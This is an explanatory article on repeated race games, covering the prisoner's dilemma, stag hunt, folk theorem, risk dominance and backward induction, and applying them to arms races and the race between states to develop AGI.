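# Cooperation and escalation in repeated arms-race and technology-race games

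## What a repeated race game is

A repeated race game is a mathematical model of rivalry over time. Two players, who may represent states, firms or laboratories, play a series of rounds. In each round, both choose simultaneously between Safe, a careful action, and Unsafe, a riskier action that brings speed or advantage. In an arms race, Safe means restraint and Unsafe means build-up. In a technology race, Safe might mean finishing a product's tests, and Unsafe might mean selling it before they are finished. After each round, the players see what the other did and can base their next choice on it.

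Such models belong to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The best-known model dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues to play the same small game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In a race, the question is whether the players keep taking risks or return to restraint after one first takes a risk and the other responds with a risk of its own.

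The stage game is the round that the players repeat. A player makes a reciprocal risky choice when it chooses Unsafe because its rival did or seems about to. For example, a firm might cut a month of safety testing after its competitor does. Escalation means either that both players keep choosing Unsafe, as when two states each add 100 missiles a year for a decade, or that the level of risk rises from round to round, as when each state adds 100 missiles one year, 200 the next, and 400 the year after.

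### Four payoffs and three games

With two actions, a round can end in four ways. A player who chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns the temptation payoff, T, while the rival earns the sucker's payoff, S. Two Safe players each earn the reward, R, and two Unsafe players each earn the punishment, P. The running example sets T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the rival's.

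| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, Unsafe gives a player 5 rather than 3 if the rival plays Safe, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival plays Unsafe. Because Unsafe is better in both cases, it strictly dominates Safe. Both players therefore have reason to choose it, and both finish with 1 when they could have had 3. Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, although both would serve less time if both kept silent. Mutual Unsafe play is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone.

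If the reward is greater than the temptation, for example R = 5 and T = 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, named for two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Safe becomes the best reply to Safe, while Unsafe remains the best reply to Unsafe, so mutual Safe play and mutual Unsafe play are both equilibria. In Deadlock, the payoffs are ordered T > P > R > S, for example 5, 3, 1, 0. Unsafe dominates, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players also do better under mutual Unsafe play than under mutual Safe play.

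| Stage game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria | Lasting mutual Unsafe play is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | both Unsafe | worse for both than restraint, though neither gains by stopping alone |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | both Safe; both Unsafe | worse for both, and avoidable if each trusts the other |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | both Unsafe | what both players prefer to mutual restraint |

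So the sight of two rivals taking risks year after year does not establish that anything has gone wrong between them. In a Deadlock they are getting the better of the two matching outcomes. (Bystanders may suffer, but their losses appear nowhere in the four payoffs.)

The stage game can also be of a different type from the whole race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which make each round a Deadlock. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but a winner may lose everything, with a probability that grows with the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59, while two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 68 × (1 − m), where m is the maximum risk. Mutual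 restraint gives the higher expected payoff once m exceeds 1 − 59/68, about 13%, and above that figure the race as a whole is a social dilemma.

In a stag hunt, a player who prefers mutual restraint may still fear being the only one to practise it. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. With R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, Safe earns 2.5 on average and Unsafe earns 2, so Safe is risk-dominant. If being left behind is worse, with S = −2, Safe earns only 1.5 and Unsafe becomes risk-dominant, although mutual Safe is still an equilibrium and the best outcome for both players.

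### Which game is the race to AGI?

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about which of these games fits the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side has a reason to break a one-off agreement to hold back, whereas in a stag hunt each side has a reason to keep the agreement as long as it believes the other will.

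*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that two countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for misuse, loss of control over the system, or instability between great powers. Both countries know all this and see it the same way.

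Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that accelerates lifts its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and brings on the cost c. It profits only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose instead that the rival accelerates. Both countries already bear the cost c, so accelerating in reply adds no danger and restores the even chance. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium however large c is. Whether mutual restraint is also an equilibrium depends on c. If the inequality holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With the invented values A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at c = 1.2. A country that accelerates against a restrained rival gets 7.2 at c = 1 and 6.2 at c = 2, compared with 7 if it holds back.

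The RAND report concludes that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger, but despite its title, it does not hold that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also written for RAND, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China are each tempted to sabotage the other. In that model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

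The opposing argument is that racing is more dangerous than this. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, is dangerous enough for each state to prefer cooperation if the other cooperates. That makes it a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing and reject it. They argue that its supporters may overrate the prize and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

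An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out where the game changes type. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A winner who keeps control of the system gets W, and the loser loses as much as the winner gains. With probability q the winner loses control, and then both sides get D, a large negative number. Against a rival who holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W + qD. This drops below 0 once

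q > W / (W + |D|),

and from there on the game is a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the crossing point is a 10% chance of disaster; if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written on social media that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". On the essay's payoffs the crossing point reaches 50% only if disaster is no worse than victory is good. One reader objected in the discussion below it that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living on more or less indefinitely, which would make W very large for the person who decides.

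Both sides so far assume equal rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a race in which one state can lead. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The model produces four situations. If the cost of losing control is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is low, and especially if the rivals are close together, both race. The other two situations fall between these extremes. One is the stag hunt, and the other is a lopsided case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. A symmetric two-by-two game cannot represent the lopsided case, which may be the one that a government in the lead fears most.

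RAND's inequality and the essay's crossing point both imply that a race is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is small relative to the prize and a stag hunt when it is large. The models differ on the magnitudes, which nobody has measured, so c and D are placeholders. Choices in the models depend on what leaders believe c and D to be, and those beliefs may differ between two countries.

A stag hunt also gives less reason for optimism than critics of the prisoner's dilemma tend to allow, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Restraint is risk-dominant only if it is the better bet against an opponent equally likely to race or show restraint. With RAND's payoffs, that requires c to exceed 2(0.5 − x)(A − B), twice the dividing line (2.4 instead of 1.2 in the invented numbers). The essay's payoffs give the same doubling. With a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, mutual pausing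 becomes an equilibrium at a 10% chance of disaster but risk-dominant only at about 18%. Ash's worry about losing also applies to risk dominance. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the essay's crossing point, but if losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 18% threshold would rise to 25%.

These figures assume, as do the RAND model and the essay, that a second racer adds no danger to that of the first. Abraham and colleagues list this among the premises that later work could change. If two hurried programmes are more dangerous than one, answering Unsafe with Unsafe increases the danger, and if the increase is large enough, Safe becomes the best reply even to an Unsafe rival. Whether reciprocal risky choice makes sense in a single round depends as much on this added danger as on the size of the catastrophe.

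### Rules for playing many rounds

In a repeated game, a choice in one round can change what the rival does in later rounds. How much those later rounds matter depends on the horizon, which is how many rounds the players expect and whether they know which is the last. Two firms bidding for ten yearly contracts have a known horizon. If chance decides after every round whether there will be another, the horizon is open, and the continuation probability δ is the chance that play goes on. With δ = 0.8, a match lasts five rounds on average. The mathematician John Nash pointed out, in comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report, that a fixed chance of stopping has the same effect as discounting future payoffs at a fixed rate.

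The action set is the list of moves open to a player in a round, here Safe and Unsafe. The strategy set is the larger list of rules that turn past play into a move. A player who remembers only the rival's last action still needs an opening move, a reply to Safe and a reply to Unsafe, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. Two of these are Always Safe and Always Unsafe. Under tit-for-tat, which Fernández Domingos and Han call Conditionally Safe, a player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last action. Under unsafe-first copying, which they call Conditionally Antisocial Safe, the player starts with Unsafe and then copies. Under grim trigger, a player plays Safe until anyone plays Unsafe, then plays Unsafe for ever, as when a state leaves an arms treaty for good after a single violation. Grim trigger is not one of the eight because it needs a longer memory.

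Five rounds with the running payoffs show how much the pairing matters. The tit-for-tat player's move comes first in each cell.

| Tit-for-tat against | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Safe, Safe | Safe, Safe | Safe, Safe | Safe, Safe | Safe, Safe | 15, 15 |
| Always Unsafe | Safe, Unsafe | Unsafe, Unsafe | Unsafe, Unsafe | Unsafe, Unsafe | Unsafe, Unsafe | 4, 9 |
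| Unsafe-first copying | Safe, Unsafe | Unsafe, Safe | Safe, Unsafe | Unsafe, Safe | Safe, Unsafe | 10, 15 |

When tit-for-tat plays against itself, both players choose Safe in every round. Against Always Unsafe, it loses the first round and then copies the rival's Unsafe move in every later round, so reciprocity leads to escalation. Against unsafe-first copying, one player chooses Safe and the other Unsafe, and they swap every round because each copies the other's last move. The pair averages 2.5 points per player per round, halfway between T and S, whereas steady restraint would have earned 3. Many treatments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma require R to be at least (T + S)/2 so that taking turns cannot beat mutual restraint. Two unsafe-first copiers do worse, staying Unsafe for all five rounds and earning 5 points each, although either would have switched to Safe if the other had.

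### Three meanings of "persists"

A claim that Unsafe play "persists" may mean that, in one match, two players who entered mutual Unsafe play were still in it when the match ended. The table above shows whether this happened for each pairing.

It may instead mean that the pattern is an equilibrium, so that neither player would gain by switching to another strategy. For repeated games, theorists usually want the stricter subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce. This rules out empty threats. Grim trigger passes the test if players value future payoffs enough. After a breach, each player expects the other to play Unsafe forever, and the best reply is Unsafe, which earns 1 a round, rather than Safe, which earns 0, so carrying out the threat is in the punisher's interest. Two tit-for-tat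 players generally fail the test. After a single slip, retaliating starts the alternation that averages 2.5 a round, while overlooking the slip would return both players to 3, so a patient player would rather overlook it.

The remaining meaning applies to a population in which players copy successful strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han use a common version of this process. A player with strategy B compares payoffs with a player who uses A and switches to A with probability 1 / (1 + exp[−β(f_A − f_B)]), where f_A and f_B are the two strategies' expected payoffs and β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. The player switches with probability one half at β = 0 and nearly always copies the better earner when β is high. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it resists rare newcomers. In five-round matches, tit-for-tat players who mostly meet one another earn 15, while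 an Always Unsafe newcomer earns 9 and does not spread. A population of Always Unsafe players also resists newcomers, because its members earn 5 while a lone tit-for-tat player earns 4. Which of these two strategies spreads depends on the starting mix, and tit-for-tat does so once it makes up more than one seventh of the population.

The same play can satisfy some of the three meanings and not others. Suppose two tit-for-tat players both know that their match will last exactly five rounds. Their restraint lasts to the end, but it is not an equilibrium, because either could play Unsafe in the last round and collect 17 instead of 15. It still survives in a population where the only alternative is Always Unsafe, because nobody there plays the strategy that would exploit it. Behaviour can also depart from equilibrium in the laboratory. When Fernández Domingos and Han raised the maximum risk in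 their race from 60% to 90%, the equilibrium among the four strategies they analysed moved from constant Unsafe play to tit-for-tat, but their participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels.

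## Theory on the length of the race

Repeated-game theory gives almost opposite results for a match that lasts exactly five rounds and one that lasts five rounds on average. If chance decides after each round whether play continues, a player who chooses Unsafe always risks later payoffs, and restraint can be an equilibrium. If both players know which round is the last, neither has later payoffs to lose in that round, and this can undo restraint in every earlier round.

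### What a breach costs

Suppose that the horizon is open and both players use grim trigger. If both stay Safe, each earns R in every round. Weighting each later round by the chance that the match reaches it gives an expected total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who chooses Unsafe in the first round earns T once. The rival then plays Unsafe for ever, so the best the player can do afterwards is P a round:

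T + δP / (1 − δ).

Staying Safe is at least as good as the breach if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the running payoffs, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, staying Safe is worth 15 and a breach 9, but at δ = 0.4 a breach is worth more, about 5.7 against 5. The chance of another round is the same after round 20 as after round 1, so a player with good reason to stay Safe at the start has the same reason in every later round.

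The condition is easier to interpret in the form δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). The left side is the expected number of rounds still to come, and the right side is the one-off gain from a breach divided by the loss in each later round. Here a breach gains 2 and then loses 2 in each later round, so the players need to expect at least one more round. In a Deadlock no value of δ is high enough, because both players prefer the punishment to restraint. In a stag hunt a breach gains nothing, so any δ satisfies the condition.

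If players also care less about later payoffs, the chance that the race continues is multiplied by the weight they give to the next payoff. For example, if a race has an 80% chance of lasting another year and a government values next year's payoff at 70% of this year's, the number to compare with the threshold is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

When δ is below 0.5, no other strategy could keep both players Safe in every round of the running example, because a player can always secure P by playing Unsafe and a rival can't threaten anything worse. Taking turns needs less patience. If the players take turns playing Safe while the other plays Unsafe, and either responds to a missed turn by playing Unsafe forever, this is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.25. The player whose turn it is to play Safe gives up 1 now in the hope of getting 5 in the next round.

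### The folk theorem

Threats of this kind can support many patterns of play besides steady restraint. Game theorists call this general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses the simplest threat, a permanent return to an equilibrium of the stage game. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than that equilibrium does.

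Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a broader version that replaces the one-shot equilibrium payoff with the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff a rival can force on a player who responds as well as possible. With two players, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can deliver any feasible combination of average payoffs above the players' minimax payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, the one-shot equilibrium and minimax payoffs both equal P, so the two versions give the same result.

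The theorem assumes that the game has no final round, δ stays constant, both players know the payoffs, and each sees what the other did. Fudenberg and Maskin also let the players coordinate on a public random signal, mainly for convenience. With three or more players, they add a condition on the payoffs.

The assumption that players see their rival's moves is perhaps the hardest of these to meet in an arms race. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the result to players who see only noisy public signals of one another's moves. Their central condition is that the signals must distinguish, at least statistically, a breach by one player from a breach by another. A treaty might not meet this condition if inspectors can detect a banned test but the evidence would look the same whichever state had carried it out.

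Under the folk theorem, restraint is one of many possible outcomes. With the payoffs in the running example, patient players can sustain an average of 3 each per round by always choosing Safe, or 2.5 each by taking turns being Unsafe. They can also sustain a lopsided arrangement in which one side is always Safe and the other is Unsafe in three rounds out of five, which gives them 1.2 and 4.2 respectively. The disadvantaged side accepts this because it would otherwise get only 1.

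Permanent mutual Unsafe play is also an equilibrium at every δ because, as Schaefer (2023) points out in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defection is always a best response to a rival who defects. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which constant Unsafe play is the only equilibrium below δ = 0.5 and many others appear at exactly that value. A longer horizon therefore makes restraint possible, but escalation remains an equilibrium, so two states in an endless build-up may be as patient as two that keep a treaty.

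A breach does not have to lead to permanent escalation. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, each holds the other to its minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to the original pattern. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again. In the running example, both play Unsafe for a fixed number of rounds and then return to Safe. Punishment lasting n rounds deters a breach if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ is at least 1. At δ = 0.8 two rounds are enough, since 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. At δ = 0.5 the sum stays below 1 for any finite n, so only permanent punishment deters a breach. Rivals can therefore use reciprocal risky choices to return to restraint, as long as both know when the punishment ends.

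### Risk dominance in a repeated race

Grim trigger does well against itself, but a player has to choose it before knowing what the rival will do. Against Always Unsafe, it earns P − S less than Always Unsafe would in the first round and the same from then on. The table gives a player's expected total payoff for each pairing.

| | Rival uses grim trigger | Rival uses Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
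| **Player uses grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **Player uses Always Unsafe** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

To find out when grim trigger is risk-dominant, with even odds on the rival's strategy, add up each row and compare the sums. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and removing the terms they share leaves

R + (1 − δ)S ≥ (1 − δ)T + P,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R) / (T − S).

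In the running example, the risk-dominance threshold is 3/5 = 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, two players who trust each other can sustain restraint, but a player who doesn't know what to expect from the other does better with Unsafe. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, call this threshold "a higher hurdle".

The payoff S affects the risk-dominance threshold but not the equilibrium threshold. If the loss from being the only one to hold back grows, so that S falls from 0 to −2, restraint is still an equilibrium from δ = 0.5, but the risk-dominance threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.71. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, object to the standard equilibrium condition because it leaves out the payoff to a player who is cheated, which determines how dangerous it is to trust someone. They find that for a significant range of payoffs and discount factors,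 every equilibrium with restraint is risk-dominated.

The trust a player needs depends on δ. The last column below gives the probability that the opponent plays grim trigger, rather than Always Unsafe, at which the two strategies do equally well.

| Continuation probability | Average number of rounds | Rounds of punishment that deter a breach | Chance of a grim-trigger rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
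| 0.5 | 2 | unlimited | 100% |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 3 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 6% |

At δ = 0.9, a player should start with Safe even if it thinks the rival will very probably play Unsafe whatever it does, because trying Safe loses at most one point. A long horizon therefore makes starting with Safe more worthwhile, an effect the folk theorem does not describe, although permanent Unsafe play remains an equilibrium.

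That is one reason to expect the higher threshold to predict behaviour better than the standard one, above which restraint is merely possible. Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a stricter threshold than the standard one from a set of axioms and found that it had strong predictive power in a laboratory test. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, offers a different explanation for why the stricter threshold predicts behaviour. Above it, there is an equilibrium that survives small disturbances to the payoffs and errors in observing the rival's moves. In this equilibrium, players choose Safe if both played Safe in the last round, choose Unsafe if both played Unsafe, and randomise otherwise.

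Risk dominance is only a rule of thumb for predicting which equilibrium players will reach, and constant Unsafe play remains an equilibrium above 0.6. The calculation compares only two strategies and assumes each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either one, though nobody has measured these odds. It also leaves out communication. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a threshold for players who can communicate before they choose, and its predictions differ from those of both earlier thresholds.

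### A known last round

Suppose both players know that the match will last exactly five rounds. In round 5, there are no later rounds to consider, so each player chooses Unsafe, which earns more whatever the other does. Both can foresee this in round 4. Since nothing they do in round 4 can change round 5, only the round 4 payoffs matter, and Unsafe is again the better choice. The same argument applies to rounds 3, 2 and 1. Each player finishes with 5 points instead of the 15 each would have earned if both had shown restraint in every round.

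This reasoning is called backward induction, and it applies to any fixed number of rounds. With the payoffs in the running example, restraint is an equilibrium in an open-ended match that lasts two rounds on average, but not in a match of exactly a thousand rounds.

The conclusion depends on what each player believes about the other's reasoning. If a player knows its rival will follow grim trigger to the end, its best plan is to breach in the last round, which earns 17 points, while breaching in round 4 earns only 15. Restraint unravels back to round 1 because the rival is also planning a last-round breach, and each player wants to breach one round before the other.

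Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson found the result disturbing because people in experiments often cooperate for at least part of a game of known length. Theorists who tried to avoid the result each changed one of its assumptions.

### Something at stake after the last round

*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) treats a repeated game as a finite stretch of play followed by an end-game. It shows that players can sustain restraint during the finite stretch if the end-game gives them a large enough credible threat. The threat only has to keep restraint from unravelling near the end, because players in earlier rounds can threaten one another with what happens in later ones.

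A stage game with several equilibria can give players a credible threat even when they know when the game will end. Benoît and Krishna proved in 1985 that if every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, a version of the folk theorem holds for long games with a known end. Players can plan to reward cooperation with a better equilibrium in the closing rounds and punish a defector with a worse one. The plan is credible because nobody gains by departing from an equilibrium alone.

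Restraint cannot last in a race with a known end if every round is a prisoner's dilemma, since that game has only one equilibrium. It may last if the race changes as it goes on. Suppose that the first four rounds have the payoffs of the running example, but by the fifth the danger has grown so much that the game is a stag hunt, with R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Mutual Safe play and mutual Unsafe play are then both equilibria of the last round, so the players can agree to finish with mutual Safe play if everyone has held back until then, and with mutual Unsafe play otherwise. A player who breaks the agreement in round 4 gains 2 but loses 4 in round 5, so restraint can last throughout the race even though everyone knows when it ends. But a player who expects mutual Unsafe play in round 5 whatever happens is not deterred by this threat.

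The threat can also come from a settlement after the race. Benoît and Krishna describe two partners in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3. Both pay into a joint account at the start, and it grows to 8 by the end. Each then names a division of the money, and they receive it only if they name the same one. An even split and a split that gives everything to one partner are both equilibria. A partner who breaks restraint can therefore be left with nothing instead of 4, while a breach in the last round gains only 3. If the game is long, the deposits are tiny compared with the total payoffs. Benoît and Krishna liken such a bonus to the gold watch that some companies give retiring employees.

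In a race with a known finish, cooperation depends in practice on whether the rivals will still need something from each other afterward. Shared revenue or access to the finished technology could give them a reason to cooperate, if receiving it depends on conduct during the race and the winner cannot simply refuse to hand it over. If the race ends with a prize for only one side, the winner may no longer need anything from the loser, so the threat of losing later benefits may not deter a side that expects to win from defecting near the end.

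### A small chance of a reciprocator

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) kept the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, but dropped the assumption that both players are certain their opponent is rational. In the model, one player thinks there is a small chance, θ, that the other can play only tit-for-tat.

A rational player then has a reputation to protect. If it chooses Unsafe after its rival was Safe, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and play follows backward induction for the rest of the match. If it imitates tit-for-tat, its rival remains uncertain. The rival does well to stay Safe against a player who appears to reciprocate, whether or not that player is sincere. Towards the end of the match, the reputation loses its value and players start to choose Unsafe.

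Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone plays Unsafe has an upper bound that depends on θ and the payoffs but not on the length of the match. In their best equilibria, meaning those that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, all Unsafe play comes near the end. With the running payoffs, it falls within the last 6/θ + 3 rounds, which is the last 63 rounds if θ is 10% and the last 603 if θ is 1%. They note that the bound is loose. It still limits Unsafe play to a small share of a match of ten thousand rounds, but it rules out nothing in a race of twenty yearly budgets, which is shorter than either figure.

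Restraint can survive even when one player is not a reciprocator and the other knows it, provided this is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If the first player is unsure whether the second knows, it keeps acting as a reciprocator, and the second goes along with the pretence because both benefit.

A variant of the model bears on the dispute over whether the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a Safe rival, as in a stag hunt. There is then an equilibrium in which both hold back until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without restraint. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, the only equilibrium is constant Unsafe play. In this model, a government's uncertainty about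 its rival's preferences can therefore lead to restraint only if the rival is also uncertain about the government's.

How strongly these results favour restraint depends on which type of irrational opponent the players have in mind. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can support any outcome the folk theorem allows by changing the kind of irrationality, while keeping its probability as small as one likes. They thought that asking which kind was plausible might help in choosing between equilibria. Benoît and Krishna reply that a single kind is enough to support every outcome, which removes the basis for choosing. The strong result for restraint comes from assuming that the irrational opponent plays tit-for-tat. Andreoni and Miller tested that model directly with people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

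### Players who cannot count, or do not mind a small loss

Abraham Neyman kept the players rational and fully informed but limited the strategies available to them. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), he showed that restraint becomes possible if the complexity of strategies is bounded, even if the bound is very large. In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1995), he measured complexity by the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry out the strategy. A machine for tit-for-tat needs two states, one for playing Safe and one for playing Unsafe.

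To stay Safe for 99 rounds against a constantly Safe rival and then choose Unsafe in round 100, a machine needs 100 states, because it must count the rounds. A machine with fewer states must choose Unsafe earlier or not at all. Against grim trigger, a machine with 99 states can wait until round 99 at the latest, where it gains 2 but then loses 2 in the final round. Since this brings no net gain, two grim-trigger machines are in equilibrium when machines are limited to 99 states.

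The theorem in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* also covers machines that can count to the last round. The result holds when the bounds on both machines' size are at least as large as the number of rounds and one of the bounds grows more slowly than exponentially as the game gets longer. But this seems a weak reason to expect restraint between governments or companies when the race is short, because an organisation that knows when the race ends can plan a breach for the final year. The argument has more force if the rounds are frequent and routine, or if players follow fixed procedures that they cannot easily rewrite.

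In Roy Radner's approximate equilibria of 1980, which Benoît and Krishna set out, players need only choose strategies whose average payoff per round is within a small amount, ε, of the best possible. Two grim-trigger players in a match of n rounds each pass up a gain of 2 in the last round, an average of 2/n per round. That average is 0.4 in a match of five rounds and 0.02 in a match of a hundred, so players who tolerate even a small shortfall can sustain restraint if the match is long enough.

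Benoît and Krishna object to this measure because a loss that is small on average can be large in total if the game is long. One alternative is to limit the total loss, but a loss that is small relative to the whole game may be large relative to what remains of it. In the last round of the running example, a player who stays Safe gets 3 when they could get 5. A player who reconsiders in that round may not care that the loss is trivial when spread over a century. The approach suits a race whose rounds matter about equally, but it offers little reassurance if the final round is worth more than all the others combined.

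When a race has a known end and participants copy successful strategies, restraint may last a long time before it collapses. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, ran simulations that kept the equilibrium structure of the finite game. Exploiters eventually drove out cooperation, but on some simulated paths at least partial cooperation flourished for extended periods first.

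### An end that everyone expects but nobody can date

Backward induction requires both players to know which round is the last, or at least a date by which the race must end. Players in most real races know that the race will end at some point, but that knowledge alone is not enough.

A very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can be enough to allow cooperation. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Neyman considers players who almost always know the number exactly and are never wrong by more than one. Each may also know that the other knows it, and so on through a great many levels, but not through all of them. Neyman shows that an equilibrium can then come close to any outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff.

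A firm deadline undermines restraint, even if the race may well stop sooner. Suppose a race has a 90% chance of continuing after each year, but a treaty is certain to end it after the tenth. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, both players would escalate in year 10 because nothing follows. Expecting this, they have no reason to hold back in year 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year 1. Uncertainty about the end protects restraint only if, in every round, the players think another round is likely enough.

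The chance of another round may also shrink as the race goes on, for instance because the rivals believe they are nearing the finish. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which this continuation probability, δ, starts close to 1 and falls towards one half without ever reaching it. With R = 2, P = 0, S = −3 and T = 5, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.6. Both players can foresee that δ will eventually drop below 0.6, so constant Unsafe play is the only equilibrium from the first round, however slowly the decline begins. If T is 4 instead, the threshold is 0.5 and δ always stays above it, so a slow enough decline makes the whole range of folk-theorem outcomes possible.

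The two versions of this race differ only by one unit in the temptation payoff. Neither has a fixed end, and the chance of another round follows the same path in both. To judge whether restraint can last, one therefore has to know how low the players expect that chance to fall and whether its lowest point is still above the threshold, not just that the end is uncertain or probably far off.

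## Theory on the number of available actions and rules

The thresholds so far assume that a player is either Safe or Unsafe and follows one of a few simple rules. Real rivals may have more actions available and more rules to choose from, and these two differences are easy to confuse. A state can freeze a missile programme, slow it, speed it up or mobilise for war, and these extra actions change what players can threaten and which breaches tempt them. It can also follow subtler rules, such as retaliating against only two out of three violations, and adding such rules changes which ones survive when players copy one another.

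### A harsher punishment

The running example can include a third action, All-out, which might stand for full mobilisation or a total break in relations. A player who goes All-out earns −2 whatever the rival does, and a rival who responds with anything milder earns −3.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe | Rival goes All-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −2 |
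| **Player plays Unsafe** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −2 |
| **Player goes All-out** | −2, −3 | −2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual All-out play is a second equilibrium of the stage game, because a player who departs from it alone drops from −2 to −3. A threat to go All-out for ever after a breach is therefore credible in the same sense as grim trigger. The breach still earns 5 once, but each later round brings −2 instead of 1, so the threshold for δ becomes

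(5 − 3) / (5 − (−2)) = 2/7,

or about 0.29, down from 0.5. Restraint becomes possible in a race that lasts only 1.4 rounds on average. Because the stage game now has two equilibria, players can also hold back for most of a race with a known end, as Benoît and Krishna showed.

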